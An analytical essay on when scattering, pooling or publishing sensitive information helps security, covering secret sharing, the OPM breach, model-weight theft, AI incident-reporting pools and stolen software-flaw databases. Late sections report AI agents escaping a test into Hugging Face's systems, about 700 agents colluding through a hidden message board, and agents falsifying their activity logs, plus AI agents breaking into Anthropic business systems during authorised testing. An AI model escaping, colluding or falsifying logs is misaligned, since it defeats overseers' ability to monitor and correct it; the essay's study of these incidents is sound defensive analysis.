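People call information "scattered" both when it is split, so that each place holds a different part, and when it is duplicated, so that each place holds a full copy. Paper records were mostly split, because copying was expensive and a courthouse had little reason to keep another county's files. Digital files tend to be duplicated through backups, email attachments and downloads to laptops, often without anyone deciding to spread copies.

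Splitting makes it harder to steal the whole, while duplication makes it easier. Suppose ten stores each have an independent 5 percent chance of theft in a given year. A secret kept in only one of them leaks with probability 5 percent. If all ten hold a full copy, the thief needs to succeed only once:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If thieves need all ten parts, their chance of reaching all ten stores is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If any three parts are enough, their chance of reaching at least three stores is about 1.2 percent.

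The owner also has to worry about losing the secret. Suppose each store has, separately, a 5 percent chance of destruction by fire or equipment failure. The arrangements then compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Chance that thieves get the secret | Chance that the owner loses it |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 5% | 5% |
| Ten full copies | 40% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| Ten parts, all needed | about 1 in 10 trillion | 40% |
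| Ten parts, any three enough | 1.2% | about 1 in 600 million |

Requiring all ten parts protects best against theft, but a single fire destroys the secret. Requiring three protects well against both dangers. Requiring only two would be worse here than keeping everything in one place, because thieves would reach at least two stores 8.6 percent of the time.

The fifteen sets of the Pentagon Papers were duplicates, so Ellsberg needed only one. The Medico family's arrest records were more like a secret split among courthouses until the FBI collected them, although each part was readable and somewhat revealing by itself.

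### Splitting a secret on purpose

The arrangement in which any three parts are enough is called threshold secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer then at MIT, begins *How to Share a Secret* (1979) with an old puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet, but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, this takes 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir found a way to do it with one number per person.

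The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The owner picks a slope at random, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The three pieces are the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Someone with only the first piece can't work out the secret, because a line through that point could have any height at x = 0. Someone with the first and third pieces can see that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, and subtract 3 from 10 to get 7.

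To require three people, the owner uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a curve of degree k − 1 lets any k people recover the secret. Shamir does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number, so that every possible secret is equally likely to someone who holds only k − 1 pieces, however powerful their computer is.

Shamir's pieces give far stronger protection than scattered paper files did, because the owner makes them so that a reader can infer nothing from one piece. A reader learns something from a page in one courthouse, and a clever reader can guess at the rest. As the database designers found, the owner of ordinary information cannot know what each reader will infer from a fragment.

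The owner can also issue new pieces without changing the secret. A thief who steals one piece before the reissue and another after it cannot combine them. With scattered papers, someone can still combine a page they copied in 1969 with one they copy decades later.

Shamir designed the method for short secrets, such as the key that unlocks a large encrypted file. It is more useful for storage than for information that people work with every day, because somebody has to reassemble the key before anyone can read the file. In one of Shamir's examples, a company's check-signing machine rebuilds the signature key from three executives' cards and then destroys it. Anyone who controlled the machine while it held the key could presumably take the key.

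### One large store or many small ones

Secret sharing doesn't help if every record is dangerous by itself and people need to be able to read it. Suppose an organization holds 100,000 such records. In a single store with a 5 percent chance of theft, the expected loss is 5,000 records. Spread over ten stores of 10,000, each with the same 5 percent chance, it is

10 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5,000

The average loss is the same with one store or ten. A single store has a 5 percent chance of losing everything and otherwise loses nothing. Using ten makes losing everything almost impossible but raises the chance of losing something to 40 percent.

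Whether one store or ten is better depends on how harm grows with the number of records. If one record is enough for a disaster, as a complete and working weapon design might be, ten stores are worse because a thief is much more likely to get at least one record. If the records reveal much more together than apart, one store is worse. This is mostly true of the personnel files, since a foreign intelligence service can use them to compare millions of people and see who is missing.

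The calculation also assumes that a large store is no more likely to suffer a theft than a small one. A large store may attract better attackers. If that raised the single store's risk to 15 percent, its expected loss would triple to 15,000 records. But one organization can also afford better defenses than ten small ones. If these cut the risk to 1 percent, the expected loss would fall to 1,000 records. In this model, pooling reduces the expected loss whenever the large store's chance of theft is lower than the average small store's. OPM had a large store but lacked the better defenses. It did not require a second form of identification for remote logins until early 2015, although federal rules had long called for one.

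Congress faced a similar choice in the 1960s, when a research council proposed a National Data Center for statistics from all federal agencies. *Electronic Record Systems and the Privacy Act*, a 1986 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, says two committees rejected the proposal even though they agreed that scattered records were inefficient. They thought Congress could oversee inefficient agencies more easily than an efficient center, and they feared that the center's limited role would grow. Both concerns were about what the owner of a large store of records might do with it, which the theft calculation leaves out.

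The CIA kept its records apart too. MuckRock's *CIA archives outline the pre-history of the infamous OPM hack* describes documents from the 1980s in which the agency was reluctant to let OPM handle its personnel information. The CIA did its own background checks, so OPM did not hold those files when it was breached. But their absence could help identify CIA officers. Anyone with OPM's data could compare it with a list of staff at an American embassy and look for supposed diplomats who had no State Department background file. According to Krebs on Security, the CIA withdrew a number of officers from Beijing after the breach for this reason.

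### Shared weak points

All of these figures depend on the assumption that thefts are independent, meaning that a break-in at one store doesn't make a break-in at another more likely. But real stores often share software, contractors and administrators.

Suppose a single flaw has a 2 percent chance of opening all ten stores at once. The chance of stealing a secret that needs all ten parts rises from one in ten trillion to about 2 percent. If any three parts are enough, the chance rises from 1.2 to about 3.1 percent. The shared flaw accounts for nearly all of the risk in the first case and most of it in the second. Running some of the stores on different software would lower that risk, while adding more stores would hardly help.

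An insider can also be a shared weak point. In Shamir's check-signing example, a dishonest executive needs two accomplices to forge the company's signature, but a technician who maintains all the executives' computers may be able to forge it alone.

The OPM theft involved a connection of this sort. According to the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), the personnel records were in a shared data center at the Department of the Interior. OPM and Interior therefore each held one of the two main collections, yet one intruder took both. If the records had been on paper, the intruder would have had to break into two buildings.

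Whether scattering protects information depends on how many places hold it, whether each holds a part or a copy, and whether someone who gets into one can get into the rest.

### Weights as a finished collection

Model weights are an extreme case of pooling, because training stores whatever the model has learned, including any hazardous knowledge, in a single set of files. In the assembly-cost inequality, stealing those files replaces the effort of obtaining every piece they contain, and much of the effort of combining the pieces, with the effort of a single break-in.

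RAND warned in 2024 that stolen weights would give an attacker direct access to a developer's "crown jewels". According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the report from a co-author's company, Irregular, RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defined five levels of security to protect against attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

Companies' progress is hard to judge because they do not publish it. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading labs were finishing level two and moving to level three. The speaker described level three as protection against organized cybercriminals or insiders, and level five as protection for a state's top target. This is one person's estimate and may be out of date. If it is roughly right, the most valuable weights are not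 yet safe from the attackers best able to use them.

Splitting protects model weights only a little. A company can divide the encryption key for stored weights among several people, but the machines that run the model need the weights in usable form. A company with many customers also runs many copies of the model at once, which gives a thief more places to try.

The size of a model's weights is a more promising obstacle. If they take up a terabyte, copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. If the company limits all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them to a hundredth of that speed, the same theft takes about nine days. The limit deliberately brings back the effort of photocopying a file page by page. But it works only if somebody is watching closely enough to catch the theft before it finishes, and the OPM intruder had eleven months.

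### Know-how is harder to lock up

Scattering does not always protect information. The techniques a company uses to make AI systems better or cheaper are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads in a way that model weights are not. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), finds that these techniques are still much harder to contain than weights.

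A useful idea is often short enough to describe in a conversation, and every researcher who knows it holds a full copy. Although the ideas are spread over many people, most are duplicated rather than split among them. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that recruiting insiders or exploiting careless talk was highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability.

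The report's central remedy is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information they need. In effect, knowledge that many people each held in full is split among them again. However, researchers who can't discuss their work make slower progress, and the strictest levels would restrict their travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave organizations to decide whether the protection justifies these drawbacks.

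### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

A security test at Anthropic is consistent with this. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that AI agents run by Cathedral found a way into some of the company's business systems in less than 12 hours. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, ran the test under an Anthropic program that lets outside researchers look for weaknesses in its systems.

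They got in through ordinary sales, human resources, administration and IT products from outside vendors. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that they had entered a limited set of systems, but said they never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day.

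The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and did not disclose all of its testing. Cathedral says it minimized its access to data. Neither has named the vendors or the flaws, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

It is somewhat reassuring that a break-in at the human resources software did not lead to the weights. Anthropic seems to have kept at least these stores from sharing a weak point. But nothing in Chowdhary's account indicates that the agents tried to reach the weights, so the break-in barely tested Anthropic's protection of them. Among other things, the agents did reach conversations about advanced models, which can leak research know-how. Many companies use similar business software, so a flaw in one vendor's product could expose several AI developers at once, even if they never share information.

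### Releasing weights cannot be undone

A developer that releases open weights gives up control, as Ellsberg did when he handed his papers to Sheehan "on the understanding, OK, it's out of my control now". The developer can take down the download page or change the license, but neither deletes the copies people already have. If somebody later finds that the model can help with an attack nobody had tested for, the developer can fix only the next version. A company that keeps its weights private can add a filter the same day or withdraw the model.

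Stolen weights are just as hard to recover as publicly released ones, and the developer may not know about the theft. After a public release, defenders at least know what everyone has and can test it themselves.

Hayden expected the OPM data to lose its value as the people in it grew old. Model weights become outdated much faster as better models appear, but an old model can still do everything it could do before. If it could help someone write a working attack on a type of software, it can keep doing so until the owners of that software fix the flaw. Some biological hazards may have no equivalent fix.

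### Does expensive hardware still protect?

Model weights are useless without a computer to run them, and the largest models need servers that few individuals own. This requirement protects against some people. It is a latent constraint in Surden's sense, like the labor of reading court files, and it lasts only as long as those servers are expensive.

It is also smaller than the price of a server suggests, because people can rent one. If a suitable server cost $300,000 to buy but $30 an hour to rent, to use invented figures, a week of continuous use would cost about $5,000. That would deter a curious teenager but not a criminal gang, and a state capable of stealing a leading company's weights would hardly notice it. One advantage of renting for defenders is that the server's owner may keep records of who used it.

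The computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance has also fallen quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved it about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that trend continues for two years, the requirement would fall to an eighth, and at the same rental prices the $5,000 week of computing would cost about $625. Most of this benefit goes to people who switch to newer models. Someone running old stolen weights gains less, but may have no reason to keep using them once a free model is as good.

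How soon that happens depends partly on how much computing power the makers of open models have. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a maker with an eighth of a leading company's computing power would match that company's current model in about two years, or sooner if it also bought more hardware. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its newest model should therefore assume that expensive hardware will only delay the ability's spread, and should warn the people who need to prepare long before the delay ends.

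## What pooling reports of misuse and weaknesses gains and risks

A developer can warn others about a dangerous ability or a new kind of misuse by sending its findings to a pool, a shared store of reports from several sources. This saves everyone with access the work of finding and combining the reports themselves. It would also save a thief that work, so a pool's risk depends largely on what it holds and who can read it.

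### Four pools of AI reports

The public AI Incident Database collects accounts of harm involving AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a private exchange among large AI companies. Developers must report some incidents confidentially to the authorities under SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, and under the European Union's AI Act.

| Pool | What goes in | Who can read it | How much detail |
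|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms involving AI, mostly from news reports | Anyone | Short descriptions of published events |
| Frontier Model Forum | Weaknesses, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | Six member companies | Can include whole collections of jailbreaks |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, summaries of internal risk assessments | The state's emergency office and officials it informs | A short, plain statement of each incident |
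| EU AI Act | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | What happened and what the company did about it |

Anyone can download the complete AI Incident Database from its website, so it holds almost nothing worth stealing. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026. Of these, 27 concerned scams and impersonation, and 11 concerned AI agents or cybersecurity.

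Daniel Atherton warns that the counts do not measure how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the new entries are about Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated election videos there and then worked backward through the local news. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for updating estimates of AI risk with new evidence, including incidents. A count that rises when an editor studies a new country is poor evidence for such updates, although single entries can still show how a harm came about.

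The Frontier Model Forum's pool holds more dangerous material. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement to share information that they signed in March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to test their own models or improve their defenses.

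According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged safety procedures, collections of jailbreaks and information about security flaws. The update gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the exchange has achieved. Storing a collection of jailbreaks is also risky, because each one can work by itself. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies, which would bring in more reports but also more readers and possibly more copies.

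### What reaches the authorities

California designed its reports of critical safety incidents to contain little detail. According to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Both kinds of report go through a confidential portal, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from Cal OES, the state's emergency office.

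A thief would probably learn little from one of these incident reports, but so would another company trying to fix the same problem. The internal risk summaries may contain more information, and the law requires the office to show them only to staff who need them.

The public can't request any of these reports. The office may pass them to legislators and the governor, but even those copies may lack details that companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027 the office must produce an annual summary that doesn't identify any company. As with the FBI's rap sheets, a legal exemption keeps the reports from the public, which also makes it harder for outsiders to check on the agency.

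That drawback has already become a problem. At a hearing in August 2026, an official from the emergency office testified that the escape of OpenAI's models from a test into Hugging Face's systems "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. SB 53 covers a limited set of events outside an evaluation, such as deaths, injuries and dangerous deception by a model. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, thought it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

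OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants a narrow definition, limited to conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) also concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so a gap in California's definition could matter elsewhere.

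Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, as the Act required, but warns that the Act may not require reports of future incidents. Euronews reports in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and an accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Three weeks later, it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first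 requests for information*.

Some incidents still reach the AI Office without a formal report. In September, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not formally reported an incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), which it would not have needed to do if its pool of reports were complete.

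A very broad duty to report would also cause problems. The Frontier Model Forum argues that overly broad definitions can bring in so many reports that officials miss the serious ones, while vague definitions lead companies to report inconsistently. It also expects companies to share less with each other if sharing can trigger a duty to report. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow duty. But their concern about sharing is reasonable for near misses, which are probably easier to discuss with other engineers than with a regulator who can impose fines.

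### How defenders gain from combining reports

Scattering obstructs defenders as well as attackers. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission reasons that signs of a coming incident are often dispersed and "easily lost" by the time a company learns what has happened. A company may be able to overcome this by keeping good logs, but not if the remaining signs are in another company's logs.

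A simplified example with invented figures shows how much combining can help. Suppose one user in 1,000 belongs to a criminal campaign, and an AI company notices behavior that is five times as likely from a campaign member as from an innocent user. The chance that this user is a criminal is still only about 0.5 percent, too low to justify much of an investigation. If three other companies notice equally suspicious and independent behavior from the same person, the odds rise by a factor of

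5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625

The chance is now about 38 percent. None of the four companies could have reached that figure alone.

However, the companies have to know that the four accounts belong to one person. If the person used different names, matching the accounts takes the kind of work that Lermen and colleagues showed language models can do. A pool built to catch campaigns could therefore strip many innocent users of their remaining obscurity. Sharing technical traces of accounts that a company has already banned would intrude less than sharing ordinary users' conversations, but it would miss more campaigns.

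OpenAI's February 2026 threat report describes a campaign that used more than one AI model. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned for help editing a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI noted that such operators may use different models at different stages.

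OpenAI could see the plan and the status report, but not the work done with other models. It would not have known that the campaign had gone ahead if the user had not come back and told ChatGPT about it. Its records would have shown only one refused request, and another provider might have seen only some unremarkable political posts. The case shows that evidence of a campaign can be spread across several providers, but it doesn't show that pooling reports would have caught this one. If the operator ran open-weight models on private machines, no provider had that part of the evidence.

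The Forum's agreement might not have covered the campaign anyway, because it defines threats as attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them. Propaganda written with a model's ordinary abilities doesn't clearly fit that definition. This narrow scope keeps the pool useful to the engineers who read it but leaves out some of the misuse for which comparing records would help most.

Reports can also be useful without matching accounts. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and found similar cases, and Meta disclosed an incident too. Each company already had the evidence but apparently had not known what to look for. A short description from OpenAI was enough, and it did not need to include the flaw its models had used.

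Investigators who examined OpenAI's records learned much more. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 of the company's agents had discovered a hidden message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local. The agents had also falsified parts of their activity logs, so the attack would have been hard to understand from any one agent's log. But OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days in June and July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

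### What happened to stores of software flaws

Pools of AI misuse and weakness reports are too new to have much of a security record. Software companies and governments have kept lists of unfixed flaws for decades, and attackers have broken into several of those lists.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tracks bugs in Bugzilla. Most entries are public, but Mozilla restricts access to those on serious security flaws until it has fixed them. In September 2015 it announced that an intruder had used a privileged account to read restricted entries. The account's owner had apparently used the same password on another website that had suffered a breach. Mozilla traced the intruder's access back to at least September 2014, with some signs that it had begun a year earlier.

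The intruder read 185 private entries. According to Mozilla, 110 of them were private for reasons unrelated to security, 22 concerned minor security problems, and 53 described severe flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the severe flaws when the intruder read about them. Of the other ten, two remained unfixed for less than a week, five for between a week and 36 days, and three for 131, 157 and 335 days.

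Mozilla believed that the intruder had used one of the ten to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site, but it had no evidence that the others were used in attacks. Most of the theft seems to have done little harm, because Mozilla had already fixed most of the flaws the intruder read about. However, the stolen reports still put people at risk if they had not updated their browsers, which left the old flaws in place.

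In 2013, two years before Mozilla's announcement, a skilled hacking group broke into a similar database at Microsoft. This was the company's internal system for tracking bugs, and it described critical unfixed flaws in Windows and other widely used software. Microsoft kept quiet about the theft, but Reuters revealed it in October 2017, citing five former employees, who thought Microsoft had fixed the flaws within months.

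It is unclear whether the theft caused harm. Microsoft compared the stolen flaws with later attacks on other organizations and found that attackers had used some of the flaws, but concluded that the attackers could have learned about them elsewhere. Three of the former employees told Reuters that the study had too little data to support this conclusion. Because Microsoft didn't announce the theft, outsiders who had been attacked at the time could not check their own evidence for a link to it.

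The harm was far greater when the stolen material included finished tools. From August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to have come from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft fixed the flaw that the most damaging tool exploited in March 2017, a month before the group released it. Many organizations had not installed the fix by May, when the WannaCry attack used the tool to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. WannaCry disrupted around a third of the hospital trusts in England. In June, another attack, NotPetya, used the same tool and caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate.

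The agency had already done the work of making the result usable (w in the assembly-cost inequality), while someone with only Mozilla's descriptions still had to do it. But publication was not the only way the tools got out. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese-linked group had used versions of some of them at least a year before the Shadow Brokers released the most damaging set, and thought the group might have reconstructed them after seeing an American attack.

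The fourth case involves trusted readers. Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws shortly before it releases fixes, so they can prepare to protect their customers. In July 2025, attackers broke into hundreds of organizations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft had told its partners about the flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7. It released its first fixes on July 8, but later found that attempted attacks had begun on July 7.

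Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a partner had leaked the information. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a leak. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May, and someone else could have found the flaws independently. In August, Microsoft stopped sending demonstration code to partners in countries, including China, where companies must report flaws to the government. It would instead send them a written description at the same time as the fix.

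These cases don't show how often stores are stolen from, because stores that haven't been seldom make the news. They suggest that the harm depends heavily on how many of the flaws can still be exploited and how close the material is to a finished attack, so a large store of mostly fixed flaws can be less dangerous than one working tool.

### The dispute over Europe's software law

A plan to create a new record of security flaws met opposition in Europe. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. The Commission's original 2022 proposal would have required manufacturers to tell ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning that attackers were exploiting a flaw in their products. Few manufacturers could fix a flaw that quickly.

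In October 2023, more than 50 security experts signed an open letter against this part of the proposal. They warned that dozens of government agencies could get access to a constantly updated list of unfixed flaws, which would attract thieves and which the agencies could use for spying. Researchers might also hesitate to report flaws to a company if their findings would soon go to governments. The experts wanted manufacturers to report within 72 hours of making a fix available, and the law to ban governments from using the reports for surveillance or attacks.

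The case for early reports is that the duty covers only flaws that attackers already know and use, and that authorities may be able to warn other likely victims. But a leaked report could let any criminal use a flaw that a single spy agency had been using carefully.

The final law keeps the 24-hour deadline but lets manufacturers give the details in stages. The first notice is only an early warning. A second, due within 72 hours, gives general information about the product, the flaw and any steps the manufacturer has taken. The full description isn't due until 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. Reports go to ENISA and to a national response team, which can delay passing them to other countries if there are good security reasons. In the most sensitive cases, even ENISA receives only limited information at first.

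These changes answer part of the objection. A thief who broke in early would find fewer instructions, but even a general notice would reveal that a particular product had a flaw worth attacking. Judge Warren's point about official confirmation applies here too, because someone who knows that an exploitable flaw exists can search for it with more confidence, and models have made that kind of search much easier.

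The reporting duty was due to begin on September 11, 2026. Its first three months are too short to show whether the system is secure, since Mozilla's intruder had access for about a year before Mozilla announced it. A better early test would be how many unfixed flaws the system holds at any one time and how often its warnings help stop an attack.

### Anthropic's public ledger

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in other people's software. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review by the security company VulnCheck. The review counted 217 flaws that the ledger lists as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 percent of the total were on record as fixed.

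The low share is not necessarily the maintainers' fault. Many are volunteers, a report takes time to check, and a model can produce reports faster than people can deal with them. Some of the 4,866 may also be minor, or already have fixes that the ledger does not yet show. But the public count lets outsiders see the backlog, which a confidential pool would hide, and ask whether Anthropic should put less effort into finding flaws and more into helping to fix them.

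An attacker learns very little from a total about where any one flaw is, but would learn more from a ledger that listed the project, affected part and severity of each unfixed flaw. A finder who wants credit without revealing these details can publish a hash, which is a short code computed from the full report. A detailed report can't feasibly be recovered from its hash. Once the finder publishes the report, anyone can check that it produces the same hash.

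Each maintainer has only the reports about their own software, so breaking into one project reveals only that project's flaws. Anthropic presumably keeps copies of what it sent, which would pool the flaws of many projects in one place. Mozilla's intruder found ten severe flaws that were still open, and a store with even a tenth of the 4,866 would hold nearly 50 times as many. AI companies that search for flaws on a large scale therefore need to protect their findings about as carefully as their models.

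### Ways to make a pool safer

In a steady state, the number of usable flaws in a pool is

flaws still open = new reports per week × average weeks until a fix

If a pool receives 20 reports a week and each flaw takes ten weeks to fix, it holds about 200 open flaws at any time. Fixing each flaw in five weeks would cut this to about 100 without any change to the pool's security. For software, faster repairs may be a pool's best protection, because they also help people who have never heard of the pool.

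Leaving detail out of a report makes it less useful to anyone who steals it. California, which requires only four items in a report, is an extreme example. Such a brief report suits a regulator who wants to know that something happened, but not an engineer who has to stop it, because a company can't test its filter against a jailbreak it hasn't seen. A pool can store a general warning and let the recipient ask the finder for the working example. The warning about the Hugging Face incident was general, but it still led Anthropic to search its records.

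Delaying a report until there is a fix, as the experts' letter proposed, keeps unfixed flaws out of the pool. But it also deprives defenders of an early warning, which they need most when an attack is under way. The EU's staggered reports are a sensible compromise because they give an early warning and hold the full description until later.

Separate storage means a thief has to break in more than once. After the 2013 theft, Microsoft moved its bug database off the main company network and required a second check at login. An AI pool could go further by keeping only an index, with each company storing its own detailed reports. A thief who stole the index would learn which problems exist and which companies have the details, but would still have to break into those companies to get them. This arrangement protects less if the companies all rely on the same vendor, and it makes the reports harder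 to analyze together.

Tiered access gives different readers different amounts of detail. Jackson and colleagues call for "transparent and tiered disclosure" in AI risk modeling, and Mozilla responded to its break-in by reducing the number of privileged users and what each could do. Tiered access still depends on the people with the most access keeping the details secret. Microsoft's partners had such access, and any partner told about the SharePoint flaws could have leaked them without breaking into anything.

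Deleting reports after a fix is probably the least effective of these measures for software, because the reports it removes describe flaws that have become less useful to attackers. It still helps people who are slow to update, as WannaCry's victims were. But researchers lose the history they need to see which mistakes recur. A pool could instead delete the working attack and keep a description of the cause. Neither approach removes copies that members have already downloaded.

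### Weaknesses that have no patch

All of the software cases involved flaws that somebody could fix, but flaws in AI models can't always be fixed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can sometimes do better than a software maker, because users don't have to install the fix. But the fix may block only one wording of an attack that works in many others, and the same attack may work on competitors' models. Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that some attacks they had developed on open models also worked on closed ones.

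With open weights, the developer can't update the copies that people already have, so a report that a released model can help with a particular attack stays usable as long as the attack works. Such reports accumulate. Suppose that two of the 20 reports arriving each week concern weaknesses that nobody can fix, while the weaknesses in the other 18 still take ten weeks each to fix. The pool would hold about 180 reports of fixable weaknesses at any time. The number of reports of unfixable weaknesses would reach 180 after 90 weeks and keep rising by 104 a year.

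If a weakness can't be fixed, waiting for a fix would keep reports of it out of the pool forever, and a rule that deletes reports after a fix would never remove them. The remaining defense is often to protect what the model could help someone attack, for instance by repairing software it can break into. The people who can do this need a warning and perhaps a demonstration, but most of the pool's members don't. It is probably safer to pool only a general warning and leave the working example with whoever found it.

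## When publishing helps defenders more than attackers

Publishing a report gives it to everyone at once, unlike sharing it through a pool, which limits who can read it. Publishing saves attackers and defenders the same work of finding and checking information, so its effect on safety depends on which side can do more with that information.

### Attention hazards

Publishing a document can be dangerous even if every fact in it is already public. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls this an attention hazard. He distinguishes it from a data hazard, which comes from specific details such as a weapon's blueprint, and an idea hazard, which comes from a general idea that a capable reader can develop without the details. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces "a vast search task" in finding the most effective, and anyone who points to those does part of the search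 for them.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 published techniques look as if they might help an attacker, only five would work, and checking one costs $2,000. An attacker who checks them in random order will on average need to check

(1,000 + 1) / (5 + 1) ≈ 167

before finding one that works, at a cost of about $334,000. Now suppose an expert publishes a review that narrows the field to 20 techniques, including all five that work. The attacker can expect to check 3.5 of them, for $7,000. If the review ranks a working technique first, the cost falls to $2,000. The review adds no new technique to the literature, but it removes about 98 percent or more of this part of the assembly cost.

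The saving depends on the cost of checking each technique. If a language model could judge each one reliably for $1, the attacker would spend about $167 without the review and $3.50 with it, so the review would hardly matter. Models can already search the biology literature cheaply, but the two that Sharma and colleagues used gave the same papers very different scores, so an expert's selection probably still saves an attacker a lot of work.

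Defenders constantly produce such selections because they have to decide what to protect first. Bostrom observes that the better they focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, give two examples of attention to biological weapons prompting others to pursue them. When Western powers publicly renounced the weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought they were useful, and developed its own. Later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a program. According to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND's Meselson Center, al-Qaeda built a rudimentary laboratory with guidance from published papers, but its plan for a large-scale attack came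 to nothing.

Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The lawsuit against *The Progressive* seems to have similarly attracted the attention of people interested in hydrogen bombs.

### Swire's model of disclosure

Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity. Military planners have long held the opposite view, as in the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief adviser on privacy, tried to work out when each is right. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four combinations:

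| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets | Information sharing |

Republishing a street map that every shop sells makes little difference to attackers or defenders. Programmers who publish their code may gain more from other people's corrections than they lose to hackers. An army that reveals where it laid its mines helps the enemy and learns almost nothing in return. The hardest case is information sharing, where a warning helps both sides a lot. Many reports of AI weaknesses are probably of this kind.

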